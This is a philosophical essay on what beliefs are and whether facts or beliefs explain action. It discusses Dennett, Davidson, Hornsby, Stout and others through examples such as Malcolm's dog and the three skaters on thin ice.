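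Dennett counts a pattern as real if the data can be described in less space than it would take to list everything. Such a description can exist whether or not anybody has noticed it. We may also give just the rule and accept some errors. Dennett thinks we do this when we use beliefs to predict what people and dogs will do. We get some details wrong, but save an enormous amount of work.

His other example was the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows about gliders can say where one will be after 400 steps without calculating what each cell will do, if nothing gets in its way. Yet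 the rules don't mention gliders, and no cell moves. People have worked out how to build a computer from such arrangements, and Dennett points out that it could play chess. An observer who knew only the rules for cells could predict every move, but only by a huge calculation, while one who took it for a chess player and looked for good moves could often predict them in seconds.

Dennett had made the same point about people in "True Believers". He imagined Martians who can predict from physics alone exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials a number and orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians would still miss something if they didn't see him as ordering shares, because he could have dialled with another finger or sent a letter, and the effect on the market would have been the same.

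### When the dog gets it wrong again

Suppose the dog saw the cat swerve and climb the maple, but still barks at the oak. We can keep the dog rational by adding a belief, perhaps that there is a second cat. If it then barks at a lamp post, perhaps it thinks the second cat has moved. As Samuel Johnson's penance in the rain showed, almost any behaviour makes sense if we are free to choose the beliefs and desires behind it, but then we no longer predict anything. Each added belief is like another entry in the list of wrong dots, and if we add one for every bark, the explanation has no advantage over a list of the barks.

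A good repair has consequences beyond the failure that prompted it. If the dog thinks there is a second cat, it should look from one tree to the other and shouldn't run off when the first cat comes down. Dennett also expects false beliefs to have their own explanation, usually one involving many true beliefs. The dog in Malcolm's story believes the cat is in the oak partly because it correctly believes that the cat was running towards that tree and is no longer on the ground.

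Some mistakes don't fit this model. In "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981), Dennett discusses a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass. A customer gives him a quarter and gets 11 cents back. If she complains, we expect the boy to blush and hand over two more cents, so it seems safe to say he thought he had given her the right change. He might have believed that 25 minus 12 is 11, that lemonade costs 14 cents, or that a dime is worth 12. Any of these would explain the 11 cents, but none fits the rest of what he knows about money. Dennett thinks there may be no correct answer to the question of which he believed. Taking the intentional stance means assuming that the boy reasons well, and here he didn't. To explain the slip, we have to take the design stance and ask how boys do subtraction and what can interfere with it.

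This helps distinguish a slip from a false belief, as when the woman opens the wrong drawer while on the phone. But Dennett gives no number of repairs at which a system stops having beliefs, and doesn't think there is one. He even says a thermostat has a few very simple beliefs, such as that the room is too cold.

Dennett also accepts that a good enough chess program has beliefs. We might predict its move by saying that it wants to protect its queen and believes that we won't give up a rook for a pawn. If we do give up the rook, the program had a false belief about us. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett describes a conversation with a designer of chess programs who said of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". Nothing like "get the queen out early" was written in the program, and the tendency resulted from many other things that the program did. Dennett thinks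 that the designer was telling the truth about how the program played, though anyone who thinks that a belief has to be a stored sentence must say that he was speaking loosely.

If it seems too generous to say that a chess program has beliefs, the trouble may be that the program can only move pieces. This gives us few ways to tell whether it believes that the queen should come out early or is just built to bring the queen out. The dog gives us more ways to tell, since it can run round the tree, give up or hear the cat in the maple. Block's table of ready-made conversations is a harder case for Dennett, because its replies to a typist show as rich a pattern as a person's.

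### The handsome yawl

Davidson begins with speakers. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he imagines that you and a companion see a ketch sail past, and the companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the smaller mast is further back on a yawl. Your companion may have misjudged where the mast is and so have a false belief. Or he may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch, and have made no mistake about the boat. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, you might well prefer the second explanation.

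We can't tell what anyone believes from what he says unless we know what his words mean, and we can't tell what they mean unless we know what he believes. Couto (2022) illustrates this with a speaker of an unknown language who says "Gavagai" and points at a rabbit. An interpreter takes him to believe that there is a rabbit there and, in the same step, takes "Gavagai" to mean "rabbit". She can do this only by assuming that he has noticed the rabbit and is right about it.

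Davidson calls this assumption charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into coherence, the assumption that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent with one another, and correspondence, the assumption that they are mostly true about the things around him. An interpreter has to be charitable, because if she allowed the speaker to be wrong about everything, she could give any sentence any meaning and make up for a strange translation by attributing a strange belief.

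The interpreter also has to make sense of what the speaker does. Davidson admired Ramsey's method of measuring beliefs with gambles, but pointed out that if we offer the gambles in words, we need to know what the words mean to the person choosing. He therefore wanted a single theory for working out meanings, beliefs and desires together from what people say and choose.

Charity limits how wrong anyone can be. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson asks whether some ancient people really believed that the earth was flat. The earth is one of several large, cool bodies that circle a hot star, and he asks how certain it is that someone who believed nothing of the kind was thinking about the earth. We can see his more general point without sharing his doubt about the ancients, who could point to the ground. A person can be wrong about something only if she is right about enough for her beliefs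 to be about that thing. Lepore and Ludwig count the impossibility of massive error about the world among the main themes of his work.

### What the dog would need

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson returns to Malcolm's dog. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? A person can believe one of these things without the other, and can tell us which she believes. Nothing the dog does seems to settle the question. In Couto's example, a dog called Fido wags his tail when his owner comes home. If the owner is the President of the United States, it sounds absurd to say that Fido believes the President is back.

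Davidson objects even to the weaker claim that the dog believes, *of* that tree, that the cat went up it. To take something for a tree, he thinks, a creature needs many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. There is no fixed list, but a dog with no beliefs of this kind would have no beliefs about trees.

These arguments are weaker than they look. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, points out that the first depends on a bad inference. Beliefs may be definite in a way that sentences also are, but it doesn't follow that a creature needs sentences to have beliefs, because something else might be definite too. She also doubts that all our own beliefs are so definite. And the dog surely knows some things about trees. It expects cats to go up them, doesn't expect to run through them and can tell them from bushes. "Tree" may be a poor word for what it has in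 mind, but the difficulty of finding an English word for the dog's belief doesn't show that the dog has no belief.

Davidson did not rest his case on these arguments. His main one, as Roskies sets it out, has three premises:

1. A creature that has any attitude to a proposition, such as hope or fear, has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has a language.

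It follows that the dog doesn't believe, hope or fear that anything is so. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, adds that Davidson accepted the converse, that anyone who can speak and interpret other speakers has such attitudes.

Davidson supports the second premise with an example of surprise. In the example, he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. To be surprised, and not just startled, he has to notice that what he believes now differs from what he believed before. So he has a belief about a belief. He also has to understand that his earlier belief was false, because whether the coin was there never depended on what he thought. Davidson means little more than this by having the concept of belief.

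He supports the third premise by arguing that we learn the difference between how things are and how we take them to be by comparing our responses with other people's. He calls this triangulation, since it involves two creatures and an object that both respond to. Murphy's teaching notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate it with two monkeys that scream and climb a tree when they see a lion. In poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, and the other can observe a response that doesn't fit the lion. According to Davidson, a monkey on its own might get hurt this way, but it could never have the idea that it had made a mistake.

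### Surprised or only startled

Roskies answers Davidson with experiments on creatures that can't talk. Karen Wynn (1992) showed five-month-old infants a toy and hid it behind a screen, then put a second toy behind the screen while they watched. When she lowered the screen, the infants saw either one toy or two, and they looked longer when there was only one. Monkeys also look longer at results that don't fit what they have seen. Roskies concludes that infants and monkeys are surprised, so either surprise doesn't require the concept of belief or the concept of belief doesn't require language.

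Davidson could say that the infants were only startled. Their longer looking shows that something in them registered the difference between one toy and two, but not that they thought "I was wrong". Roskies replies that an infant who compares what it expected with what it sees, and gives more weight to what it sees, already grasps the difference between belief and reality. That standard is generous, because a machine that counts bottles on a conveyor belt can compare an expected number with the number it detects and correct its records. But if Davidson insists on more, he makes the second premise harder to believe. Two-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", but most children don't pass the false-belief test until they are about four. If having the concept of belief requires passing this test, many children who plainly have beliefs lack the concept.

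Roskies thinks Davidson's argument seems convincing because the meaning of "concept of belief" shifts. In the second premise the phrase has to mean something simple enough for every believer to have, and in the third it has to mean something complicated enough to need language. Couto notes that Davidson later stopped relying on surprise and spoke only of the concept of belief. This avoids the objection about infants' looking times, but it doesn't explain why a believer must have the concept.

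It doesn't obviously follow from the fact that a belief can be false that whoever has it must *know* that it can be false. *Awareness of Belief* (Butterfill 2001), which is about how we think about other people's beliefs, offers a useful comparison with maps. Someone might be able to find her way around Bielefeld with a map, and to tell a good map from a bad one, without understanding that the map works because it represents the city. A dog might use its beliefs in the same way, dropping those that lead it to empty trees without any idea of what was wrong with them.

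Davidson's best reply is that such a dog only changes its responses and doesn't correct mistakes. He says that training a dog or a child not to make a mess indoors is like fixing a bath so that it won't overflow. We have improved how it works, but we haven't taught it that what it did before was *incorrect*. Murphy makes a similar point about a male wasp that tries to mate with an orchid resembling a female. Whether the wasp has made a mistake depends on whether it was trying to reproduce or just to copulate, and nothing in its life distinguishes these aims.

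The wasp example shows that a creature can't make a definite mistake without a definite aim, but it doesn't show that the creature has to *recognise* its mistakes. The dog's aim is much clearer than the wasp's. If the cat yowls in the maple, the dog will leave the oak at once and bark up the maple, so it was after the cat and not just barking at the oak for its own sake. Its false belief that the cat was in the oak explains why it was there before the yowl, and losing that belief explains why it left. We can explain both without supposing that the dog thought about its own belief.

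Couto reads Davidson as arguing only that we could never confirm that dogs think, not that they don't. On her view, we may use beliefs to explain what Fido does, but we could also describe his behaviour without them, as we could a heat-seeking missile's. She finds support in "Thought and Talk", where Davidson calls what he has just outlined "not an argument, but a proposal". Her reading fits his remarks about the oldest tree in sight, which are mainly about evidence. It is harder to reconcile with his claim that nobody can have a belief without the concept of belief, since that claim is about what believing requires, not just how we could detect it.

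Couto applies the same doubt to vervet monkeys. Young vervets often give the wrong alarm call, and adults seem to correct them. Couto says we can't know whether the adults are correcting an error or merely reacting to a stimulus. But someone could raise this doubt about people too. A teacher who says "No, that's a ketch" is also making sounds that her training has disposed her to make. If the fit between her words and everything else she does is enough to answer the doubt for her, then a less rich fit should count for something for the monkeys.

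### If nobody had been at the window

If having a belief consists in being interpretable, the dog's belief may seem to depend on whoever is watching the dog. Davidson sometimes encourages this thought. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* quotes his description of beliefs as "constructs" that serve a purpose in our theories of other people. Roskies finds this in tension with Davidson's view that mental events are physical events, which occur whether or not anyone interprets them.

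But behaviour can be interpretable without anyone interpreting it. If everyone had been out, the dog would still have behaved in a way that an observer could have made sense of. The encyclopedia entry compares Dennett's beliefs with the equator. No line is painted across the Congo, but the equator runs through it, and did so before anyone drew a map. The observer matters in a more limited way, because we call behaviour rational by our own standards, and creatures with very different standards might not care about the pattern we pick out. They would be ignoring something real, as the Martians did when they watched the stockbroker's fingers.

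Rival interpretations are a more serious problem. Dennett and Davidson both accept that two incompatible sets of beliefs may fit equally well with everything a person does or would do. In such a case, they say, there is no further fact about which set is right. Davidson compares the two sets to two scales of temperature. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is more correct. Dennett, in "Real Patterns", allows for larger differences. Two people could pick out different patterns in the same noisy data, each treating as noise some of what the other explains. Their predictions would sometimes differ, and each person might predict well enough overall to keep using his own pattern.

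The choice of interpretation hardly matters for the dog. One observer says it thinks the cat is up the oak, another says it thinks the thing it was chasing is up there, and both say it is wrong. But the companion who admired the yawl either has a false belief about where the mast is or has a true belief and uses words unusually, depending on the interpretation. Switching temperature scales never changes whether the water has frozen, but switching between these interpretations changes whether he is mistaken. Usually we can find out whether he is by asking him to point to the smaller mast, or to say what a ketch is. If his answers to all such questions fitted both interpretations equally well, Davidson and Dennett would have to say that there was no fact about whether he had made a mistake.

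## The skater and the thin ice: whether facts or beliefs explain action

The people watching Malcolm's dog said it was barking at the oak because it thought the cat was up there. If the cat really had climbed the oak, they could have said the dog was barking there because the cat was there, without mentioning what the dog thought. An explanation-first account of belief requires that some explanations by facts are not just short for explanations by belief. If they all were, we couldn't use them to define belief.

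### Three skaters

Hornsby (2008), in *A disjunctive conception of acting for reasons*, argues that we can't understand acting for a reason without giving a place to knowledge. Her main example, adapted from Ryle, is about skating on a pond.

Edna keeps to the edge of the pond because the ice in the middle is thin, and she knows that it is. Edmund also keeps to the edge, because a normally reliable friend has told him the ice in the middle is thin. The friend has no idea whether it is and just wants to keep Edmund away from the middle. As it happens, the ice is thin. We can add a third skater, Edwin, whose friend plays the same trick on him at a pond where the ice is thick all the way across.

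All three believe that the ice in the middle is thin, none of them wants to fall in, and they all skate round the edge in the same way. We can say that each of them kept to the edge because they believed the ice was thin. We can also say that Edna kept to the edge because the ice *was* thin, but we can't say this of Edwin.

Hornsby thinks we can't say that Edmund stayed where he was because the ice was thin, either. The ice is thin, he believes it is, and its being thin is an excellent reason for him to stay where he is. But the thin ice had nothing to do with his staying there, and he would have done the same at Edwin's pond. So a person can act on a true belief, and the fact believed can favour the action, without the person acting because of that fact. Hornsby concludes that to act because of a fact, a person must have registered it, which requires knowledge.

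### The reason as a cause

Davidson took the explanation that the three skaters share to be the fundamental one. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), he held that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards actions of some kind, and believes that her own action is of that kind. Edna wants to do things that will keep her out of the water, and believes that skating round the edge is one of them. Davidson called such a pair a "primary reason" and claimed that it causes the action.

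According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in 1963 were convinced that reasons could not cause anything, and Davidson did more than anyone to change this. A. I. Melden, for example, had argued that we can't understand a motive without reference to the action it is a motive for, so it can't explain the action the way a spark explains an explosion. But a connection in meaning doesn't rule out a causal one, as the example of the magnet and the iron filings shows.

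Davidson's best-known argument for causation starts from the fact that people often have more reasons than they act on. Suppose Edna's sister is standing on the bank, and Edna would like to talk to her. Edna now has two reasons to keep to the edge, and either would make sense of her doing so. Yet she may keep there only because of the ice, and would have done so even if her sister had stayed at home. Davidson asks what makes the ice her reason, and answers that one pair of attitudes caused her to keep to the edge and the other didn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* reports that he thought only causation could account for this difference.

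*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* replies that saying one reason caused Edna's action doesn't fully explain why she acted on it rather than the other, because we also want to know why that one caused it. Davidson's followers have to add that the reason was motivationally stronger, and philosophers who deny that reasons are causes can say this too. But those philosophers still have to explain what strength is. If a stronger reason is just one with more power to make someone act, it is hard to see how they have avoided causation.

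Causation isn't enough by itself, as Davidson later showed with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the danger and believes that letting go would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They caused him to let go, but he didn't let go for that reason. A desire and belief must therefore cause the action in the right way, and it is difficult to say what that way is.

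None of this shows that a reason has to be a belief and a desire, since thin ice can be a cause too. Stout accepts that reasons are causes, but he rejects the claim that every explanation of an action depends on a primary reason inside the agent. His example is Boris, who returns a jacket because he can't afford it. Many philosophers would say that the real explanation is that Boris *thought* he couldn't afford it, and that once he thought so, it didn't matter whether he could. Stout calls this the "internalist shift". Someone who makes it can still say that Boris's lack of money explains why he returned the jacket, but only because it explains his belief, which in turn explains the action.

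### The argument from false beliefs

Stout thinks the best argument for the internalist shift comes from error. He had trouble finding a full statement of the argument in print, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to need one, so he reconstructed it from Davidson's remark about someone who steps on another person's toes in revenge. Davidson says the first injury doesn't explain the revenge unless the avenger believes it happened, but "the belief alone, whether true or false, explains my action".

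Applied to the skaters, the argument goes like this:

1. Edwin is wrong about the ice, so what explains his keeping to the edge is his belief and not the state of the ice.
2. The same explanation works just as well for Edna, because she also believes that the ice is thin.
3. If we can completely explain an action without mentioning a certain fact, that fact is not an essential part of any basic explanation of the action.
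4. So, at the basic level, Edna and Edwin keep to the edge for the same reason.
5. So the thin ice is not part of the basic explanation even of what Edna does.

Stout supplies step 3, which people who find the argument convincing usually don't state. This step rules out an action having two different explanations that are both complete and equally basic.

One explanation is more basic than another, in the relevant sense, if the second holds only because the first does. A mild winter may explain why a tree died, but only because it allowed honey fungus to infest the tree. Davidson's followers think the thin ice is like the mild winter, and explains what Edna did only because it led her to believe that the ice was thin.

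Stout compares the picture behind step 3 to a set of Russian dolls. We take off the outer doll, the explanation by facts, by changing the ice so that the belief is false. The explanation by belief is still there, so we conclude that it was inside the explanation by facts all along. He thinks the two kinds of explanation belong to different categories rather than a single series, so both can be complete without competing.

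Davidson's followers also have a reason to be wary of step 3. A physiologist might one day explain every movement of Edna's legs without mentioning her beliefs. Step 3 would then imply that her *belief* isn't part of the basic explanation either. Davidson's followers could reply that step 3 applies only to reason explanations, and that the physiologist hasn't given one. This restriction is sensible, but it makes step 3 harder to defend. Step 3 no longer follows from a general principle about explanation, and whether an action can have two equally basic reason explanations is what Stout and Davidson disagree about.

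Rejecting step 3 blocks the argument, but Stout still has to show that an explanation by facts can be basic. He argues that when a fact explains an action, the action results from a process that adapts what it produces to what there is reason to do. If the ice had been thick, Edna would have skated across the middle, but Edmund would still have stayed at the edge because his friend would have told him the same story. So Stout can agree with Hornsby that the thin ice explains what Edna did but not what Edmund did, without mentioning what either of them believed.

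The obvious objection is that Edna's skating adapts to the ice only because she has beliefs about it. Stout replies with an argument that John McDowell, following Thomas Nagel, used about desire. Although Edna would have had no reason to keep to the edge unless she wanted to stay out of the water, it doesn't follow that her desire is one of her reasons. Seeing that she acts for a certain reason may be what entitles us to say she has the desire. Stout says the same about belief, though McDowell did not go that far. Stout's reply depends on whether he can define belief by how action is explained, as he later tries to do.

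### How things seem to the skaters

Another version of the argument from false beliefs concerns what the skaters are aware of. Edna can't tell from how things seem to her that she isn't in Edwin's position. He is aware of his belief, but not of any thin ice, because there isn't any. So it can seem that Edna too is aware only of her belief, and that the ice can't be *her* reason for doing anything.

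Stout agrees that people need some direct awareness of the reasons they act on. But he denies that to be aware of something, we must be able to tell it apart from everything else on the spot. A man who sees Sarah might not be able to distinguish her from a perfect double. He could find out which of them he was looking at by following her home, but he sees Sarah even if he doesn't. Similarly, Edna could check the ice.

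Philosophers have long used an argument of the same form about perception. Someone who hallucinates a rabbit sees only an appearance, and her experience might be just like that of someone who sees a real one, so perhaps nobody ever sees more than appearances. McDowell answers, in a view known as disjunctivism, that when it appears to someone that there is a rabbit, either the fact that there is a rabbit is plain to her, or it merely appears so. These are different situations, even if she can't tell them apart, and we shouldn't assume that the mere appearance is also present when she sees a rabbit.

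Stout thinks this is the wrong model for action, because it would mean rejecting step 2 and denying that Edna and Edwin share an explanation. It seems plain that they do. Someone can be directly aware that it is raining and directly aware of believing that it is, so we needn't choose between the fact and the belief.

Hornsby's own version of disjunctivism escapes this criticism. In one of her examples, Maja has read a notice about a lost pet rabbit, sees a rabbit and runs towards it. In another version of the story, she hallucinates a rabbit and runs the same way. Hornsby says that in both cases Maja runs because she believes that a rabbit is there. When Maja sees the rabbit, there is a further explanation, which is that a rabbit is there. Hornsby's formula for acting on a belief, where *p* is any proposition, is:

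Someone who acts because she believes that *p* acts either because she knows that *p*, and so because *p*, or because she merely believes that *p*.

"Merely believed" means "believed without knowing", so the formula would be circular as a definition, and Hornsby doesn't offer it as one. The informative part is "and so because *p*". When we say that Edna kept to the edge because she believed the ice was thin, what we say is true but incomplete, though a bystander who hadn't checked the ice could say no more. Hornsby and Stout therefore both think two explanations are true of Edna. They differ about what the explanation by facts requires, since Hornsby thinks it holds only because Edna *knows* about the ice.

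Hornsby also argues that we understand explanations by belief only because we understand explanations by facts. Ann tells Sam that she will meet him at a café on Beech Street, then realises that she has given him the wrong street. She sees that Sam has a reason to go to Beech Street, although there is no reason for him to go. His belief gives him a reason because, if Ann were on Beech Street, that would be a reason to go. This is a good argument that we need the idea of one thing favouring another to understand what Sam does, but Davidson could accept that. We might know that Ann's presence *would* favour going to Beech Street and still think that such facts explain what people do only through their beliefs.

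### Did Edwin have a reason?

Alvarez (2008) argues in *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'* that Davidson's claim that a reason is partly a belief depends on confusing what someone believes with her believing it. She imagines giving money to a cousin who says he needs it for his rent but really wants a plasma television. When she finds out, she learns that what moved her to give it was false. But she did believe that he needed the money. So she must have been moved by what she believed, that he needed it, rather than by her believing it.

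Hornsby gives two cases that support this. A woman calls the police because she believes that someone is always following her, and a man goes to the doctor because he believes that someone is always following him. The woman's reason is that someone is following her. The man's reason is that he has this belief, which he thinks may be a symptom of paranoia. If reasons were always states of believing, we could not distinguish her kind of reason from his.

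On Alvarez's view, Edwin had only an apparent reason to keep to the edge, and an apparent reason is not a reason. It moved him because he took it to be true and thought it favoured staying where he was. We can still truly explain what he did by saying that he believed the ice was thin, but he did not act on the fact that he believed it. Because Alvarez separates what moved Edwin from what explains his action, she doesn't need to say that a falsehood explains anything.

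In *Practical Reality* (2000), Jonathan Dancy allows that an explanation of an action can be correct even though the reason it gives is false. On this view, Edwin's reason for keeping to the edge was that the ice was thin, and this explains what he did even though the ice was thick. One attraction of the view is that it treats the three skaters alike without making their reasons mental states.

Alvarez objects that "because" doesn't work like this. It sounds paradoxical to say "She's giving him the money because he needs it, although he doesn't." A defender of Dancy could avoid the paradox by saying that Edwin kept to the edge for the reason, *as he thought*, that the ice was thin. But adding "as he thought" seems to turn this into an explanation by belief. The objection is strong against anyone who puts explanations by facts first, since if the ice wasn't thin, there is no such fact to explain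 what Edwin did.

Edmund's case is awkward for both Dancy and Alvarez. Dancy holds that all three skaters acted for the same reason, so he needs to add something to explain what was special about Edna. Alvarez can distinguish Edna from Edwin, but Edmund's belief that the ice is thin is true, and he takes its thinness to favour keeping to the edge. On her account, that makes it a reason he acted for, so we should be able to say that he kept to the edge because the ice was thin. Hornsby denies this. In "How Knowledge Works" (1999), John Hyman holds that a reason someone acts for must be something that person knows. Alvarez notes that she would have to modify her view if he is right. Edmund would then have only an apparent reason, even though he is right about the ice.

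Alvarez also leaves open whether explanations by facts are short for explanations by belief. Her arguments show that it is a mistake to infer from cases of error that our reasons are states of mind, but someone could agree and still hold that beliefs are the basic explanation of our actions.

### Luck again

Nick Hughes and Dustin Locke have separately argued that Edmund's lack of knowledge is not what matters. Cunningham, in *Knowledgeably Responding to Reasons*, discusses Locke's example, in which aliens disguised as exact copies of Edmund's mother have invaded his house. Edmund happens to ask his real mother about the ice. She inspected it that morning and tells him, correctly, that it is too thin. Any of the aliens would have told him that it was safe.

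Many philosophers think Edmund doesn't *know* that the ice is thin in this story, because he could so easily have asked an alien. Yet Locke thinks Edmund stays off the ice because it is thin. On his account, a fact can be someone's reason only if it helps to explain why they believe it. The state of the ice explains what the real mother said, and so explains what Edmund believes. In the original story, it didn't explain what his deceitful friend said.

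If Locke is right, the lucky skater is much less of a problem for Davidson. Davidson's followers can say that the thin ice led Edna to believe it was thin, and that her belief led her to keep to the edge. Edmund's belief came from his deceitful friend rather than from the ice.

Cunningham defends Hornsby by questioning whether it is obvious that the thinness of the ice is the reason Edmund acts on when he stays off it. A fact can cause someone to do what she thinks it favours without being the reason she acts on. For example, a nervous woman at the foot of a cliff may think that her nerves are a good reason not to climb, but they may directly cause her to refuse without her acting on that reason. Cunningham thinks such cases should make us less sure about Edmund.

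This isn't very persuasive. Edmund asks about the ice, believes someone who has looked at it, and stays off for that reason. Aliens in other rooms don't make his staying off resemble a failure of nerve. It seems better to say either that he does know about the ice, an answer Cunningham finds somewhat attractive but doesn't rely on, or that Hornsby's requirement is slightly too strong.

But the two-stage explanation isn't complete either. Suppose the thin ice cracks loudly and frightens a dog, which knocks Edmund over, and the blow to his head leaves him convinced that the ice is thin. The thin ice now explains his belief, which explains why he keeps to the edge, but he still doesn't seem to be responding to the fact that the ice is thin. Locke can allow this, because he has stated only a necessary condition for acting on a fact. Someone who wants to build explanations by facts out of explanations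 by belief must also say how the fact has to lead to the belief, and if the answer is "by giving him knowledge", she has returned to Hornsby's view.

### The same movements

If we filmed the three skaters, we might not be able to tell the films apart. It may therefore seem that whatever explains one skater's movements must explain the movements of all three, and that only their beliefs and desires could do so.

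Gibbons (2001), in *Knowledge in Action*, answers an argument that psychology can ignore whether beliefs are true. Alice stops her car at a red light. Her psychological duplicate, with the same beliefs and desires, presses the brake pedal in a car with faulty brakes and rolls into the junction. Defenders of the argument say that the two women did the same thing in the sense that matters, because both *tried* to stop. Gibbons replies that this assumes what it is meant to prove. Copying Alice's beliefs does not copy whether they are true, and we would count the two women as acting alike only if we had already decided that truth made no difference.

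He also thinks it is hard to know where to stop. If faulty brakes mean psychology can't explain why Alice stopped the car, then a jammed pedal means it can't explain why she pressed the pedal, and glue on her shoe means it can't explain why she moved her leg. In the end, it could explain only attempts. Stout draws a similar consequence from the internalist shift, that an action is no more than an inner effort, and he finds it disastrous. Hornsby had accepted something close to it in 1980, when she argued that actions are events inside us.

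The skaters are harder for Gibbons than the two drivers, because all three succeed in skating round the edge. But Edna also keeps off thin ice, whereas Edmund does so by luck and Edwin has no thin ice at his pond to keep off. To explain how Edna stayed off thin ice all afternoon, it isn't enough to say that she wanted to and thought she knew where it was, since the same was true of Edwin.

Gibbons argues that adding true belief isn't enough either, and tells three stories about a woman called Cindy who wins a lottery:

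- She buys a ticket, knowing that her chance is one in a million.
- She wrongly believes, with good justification, that someone has rigged the lottery for her, and so believes that her ticket will win.
- She *knows* that someone has rigged it for her and that her ticket will win.

She wins intentionally only when she knows she will win. In the story where she is wrong about the rigging, her belief that she will win is true, but her win is as much a fluke as it would be in a fair lottery.

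She may have failed to win in the way she had planned, but Gibbons describes a case where everything goes to plan. Bobby's only plan is to blow up his uncle's house by pressing a button on a remote control. A security satellite intercepts the signal and sends the uncle a warning, which happens to be on the frequency that sets off the bomb. Yet Bobby doesn't set off the bomb intentionally. He correctly believes that pressing the button will set it off, but he doesn't know that it will.

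Edmund resembles Bobby, and Gibbons's argument suggests that Edmund doesn't keep off thin ice intentionally, even though he is trying to. But each skater keeps *to the edge* intentionally, and nothing Gibbons says rules out explaining that by belief and desire. He has shown that explaining some of the things we do takes knowledge as well as belief, but not that explaining all of them does.

Gibbons rejects the suggestion that knowledge adds nothing to its ingredients, such as belief, truth and justification. He argues that general explanations can capture what lists of details miss. Saying that Alice's beliefs about how to stop were true rules out faulty brakes, glue and everything else that would have made them false, without listing these things. He adds that a belief also depends on more specific facts, so anyone who drops knowledge in favour of its ingredients will find it hard to keep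 belief.

Hornsby says that examples in Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) show that knowledge can sometimes give the most powerful explanation of what someone does. The skaters could be another example. Suppose a stranger calls out that the ice in the middle is fine. If Edna has seen water seeping through it, she will probably stay where she is, whereas Edmund has only his friend's word to go on and may well try the middle. The difference comes from how each came to believe the ice was thin, which we would miss if we looked only at what they believed before the stranger called. But knowledge doesn't always last longer than mere belief, and if Edmund were stubborn enough, he would stay where he is too.

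### What comes before belief

If facts can explain actions directly, our explanations don't have to start with belief, and we could try to define belief in terms of them. But Hornsby's defence of explanations by facts may bring belief back in. She says that the fact that the ice is thin explains what Edna does only if Edna knows that fact. If knowing something consists in believing it and meeting some further conditions, we have to understand belief before we can understand these explanations, so using them to define belief would be circular.

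Hornsby doubts that knowledge requires belief, and her formula doesn't assume it. Hyman, as Cunningham describes his view, reverses the order of explanation and takes knowing that the ice is thin to be the *ability* to do things for the reason that it is thin. Stout avoids the difficulty by saying that Edna's skating is adapted to the ice and leaving her knowledge out. On either view, someone could explain why Edna kept to the edge before saying what a belief is. They would then have to say what it is for Edwin to believe that the ice is thin, when there is no thin ice for him to know about or for his skating to adapt to.

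## Watering the plant: Stout's definition of belief by how action is explained

Stout wants to say what a false belief such as Edwin's is without starting from states of mind, so he first describes how facts explain what people do when nothing goes wrong. In one example from his thesis, he watered a plant so that it would not die in the drought. This reason is about the plant and the weather, and we can understand it without knowing anything about his mind.

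Philosophers who treat this as short for an explanation by belief and desire would say that his action had a purpose because a belief and a desire explain it. Stout instead thinks an explanation by facts can already show that the watering had a purpose, and he then uses purposes to define beliefs and intentions.

### What the watering responds to

Many things in nature tend towards some result without having a purpose. If we disturb the water in a U-shaped tube, it settles until the levels on both sides are equal, but nothing makes that result worth achieving. Watering a plant in a drought is worth doing if the plant is worth keeping, and Stout thinks the watering happens because it is worth doing. Like Edna's skating, it results from a process that adapts to what there is reason to do, so the person would not have watered the plant if it had rained in the night or if the plant had been a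 cactus.

A fact can favour an action and help to cause it without this kind of process. Dirty dishes are a health hazard, which is a reason to wash them. But suppose the hazard affects someone else so much that he threatens to kill Stout unless Stout washes them. Stout then washes them to avoid being killed. The hazard helped to cause this, but it wasn't his reason for washing them.

No process can adapt to facts that nobody could discover. If someone has turned a signpost round, a traveller who follows it will go the wrong way, however careful he is. Stout therefore makes what is rational depend on the information available, which can differ from what the agent is aware of. If the traveller doesn't look at a correct signpost in front of him, the information is still available.

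Perception and reasoning are also part of the process. On this view, feeling the soil is as much a part of looking after a plant as filling the can, and we need not treat it as an earlier step that gives the gardener beliefs.

### When the plant is dead

We can extend Stout's example to a case he doesn't discuss, in which the plant is already dead. Martha comes home during a drought, finds her fern drooping, and waters it. The fern died two days ago, but a dead fern can look like a thirsty one for a while.

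The process that normally fits her gardening to the facts has gone wrong, since there is no reason to water a dead fern. But the only part that failed was finding out whether the fern was alive. She filled the can from the rain barrel because the tap was off, soaked the soil rather than the leaves, and moved the pot out of the sun. There would have been reason to do all this if the fern had been alive.

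Stout defines belief by the part of the process that still works:

1. The full process adapts what an agent does to what there is reason to do. It includes finding out whether *p* is true when that matters.
2. A narrower process takes *p* for granted. In situations where no more finding out about *p* occurs, it leads the agent to do whatever would be rational if *p* were true.
3. An agent believes *p* if and only if a narrower process of this kind runs her.

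Martha counts as believing that the fern is alive because she is disposed to act in this way. Her belief is false because the fern is dead, but the definition would apply to her in the same way if it were alive. Stout (1996) defined belief along the same lines in *Things That Happen Because They Should*. In the version that Butterfill quotes, an agent believes a proposition if and only if the process producing her behaviour follows a method of justifying actions that works on the assumption that the proposition is true.

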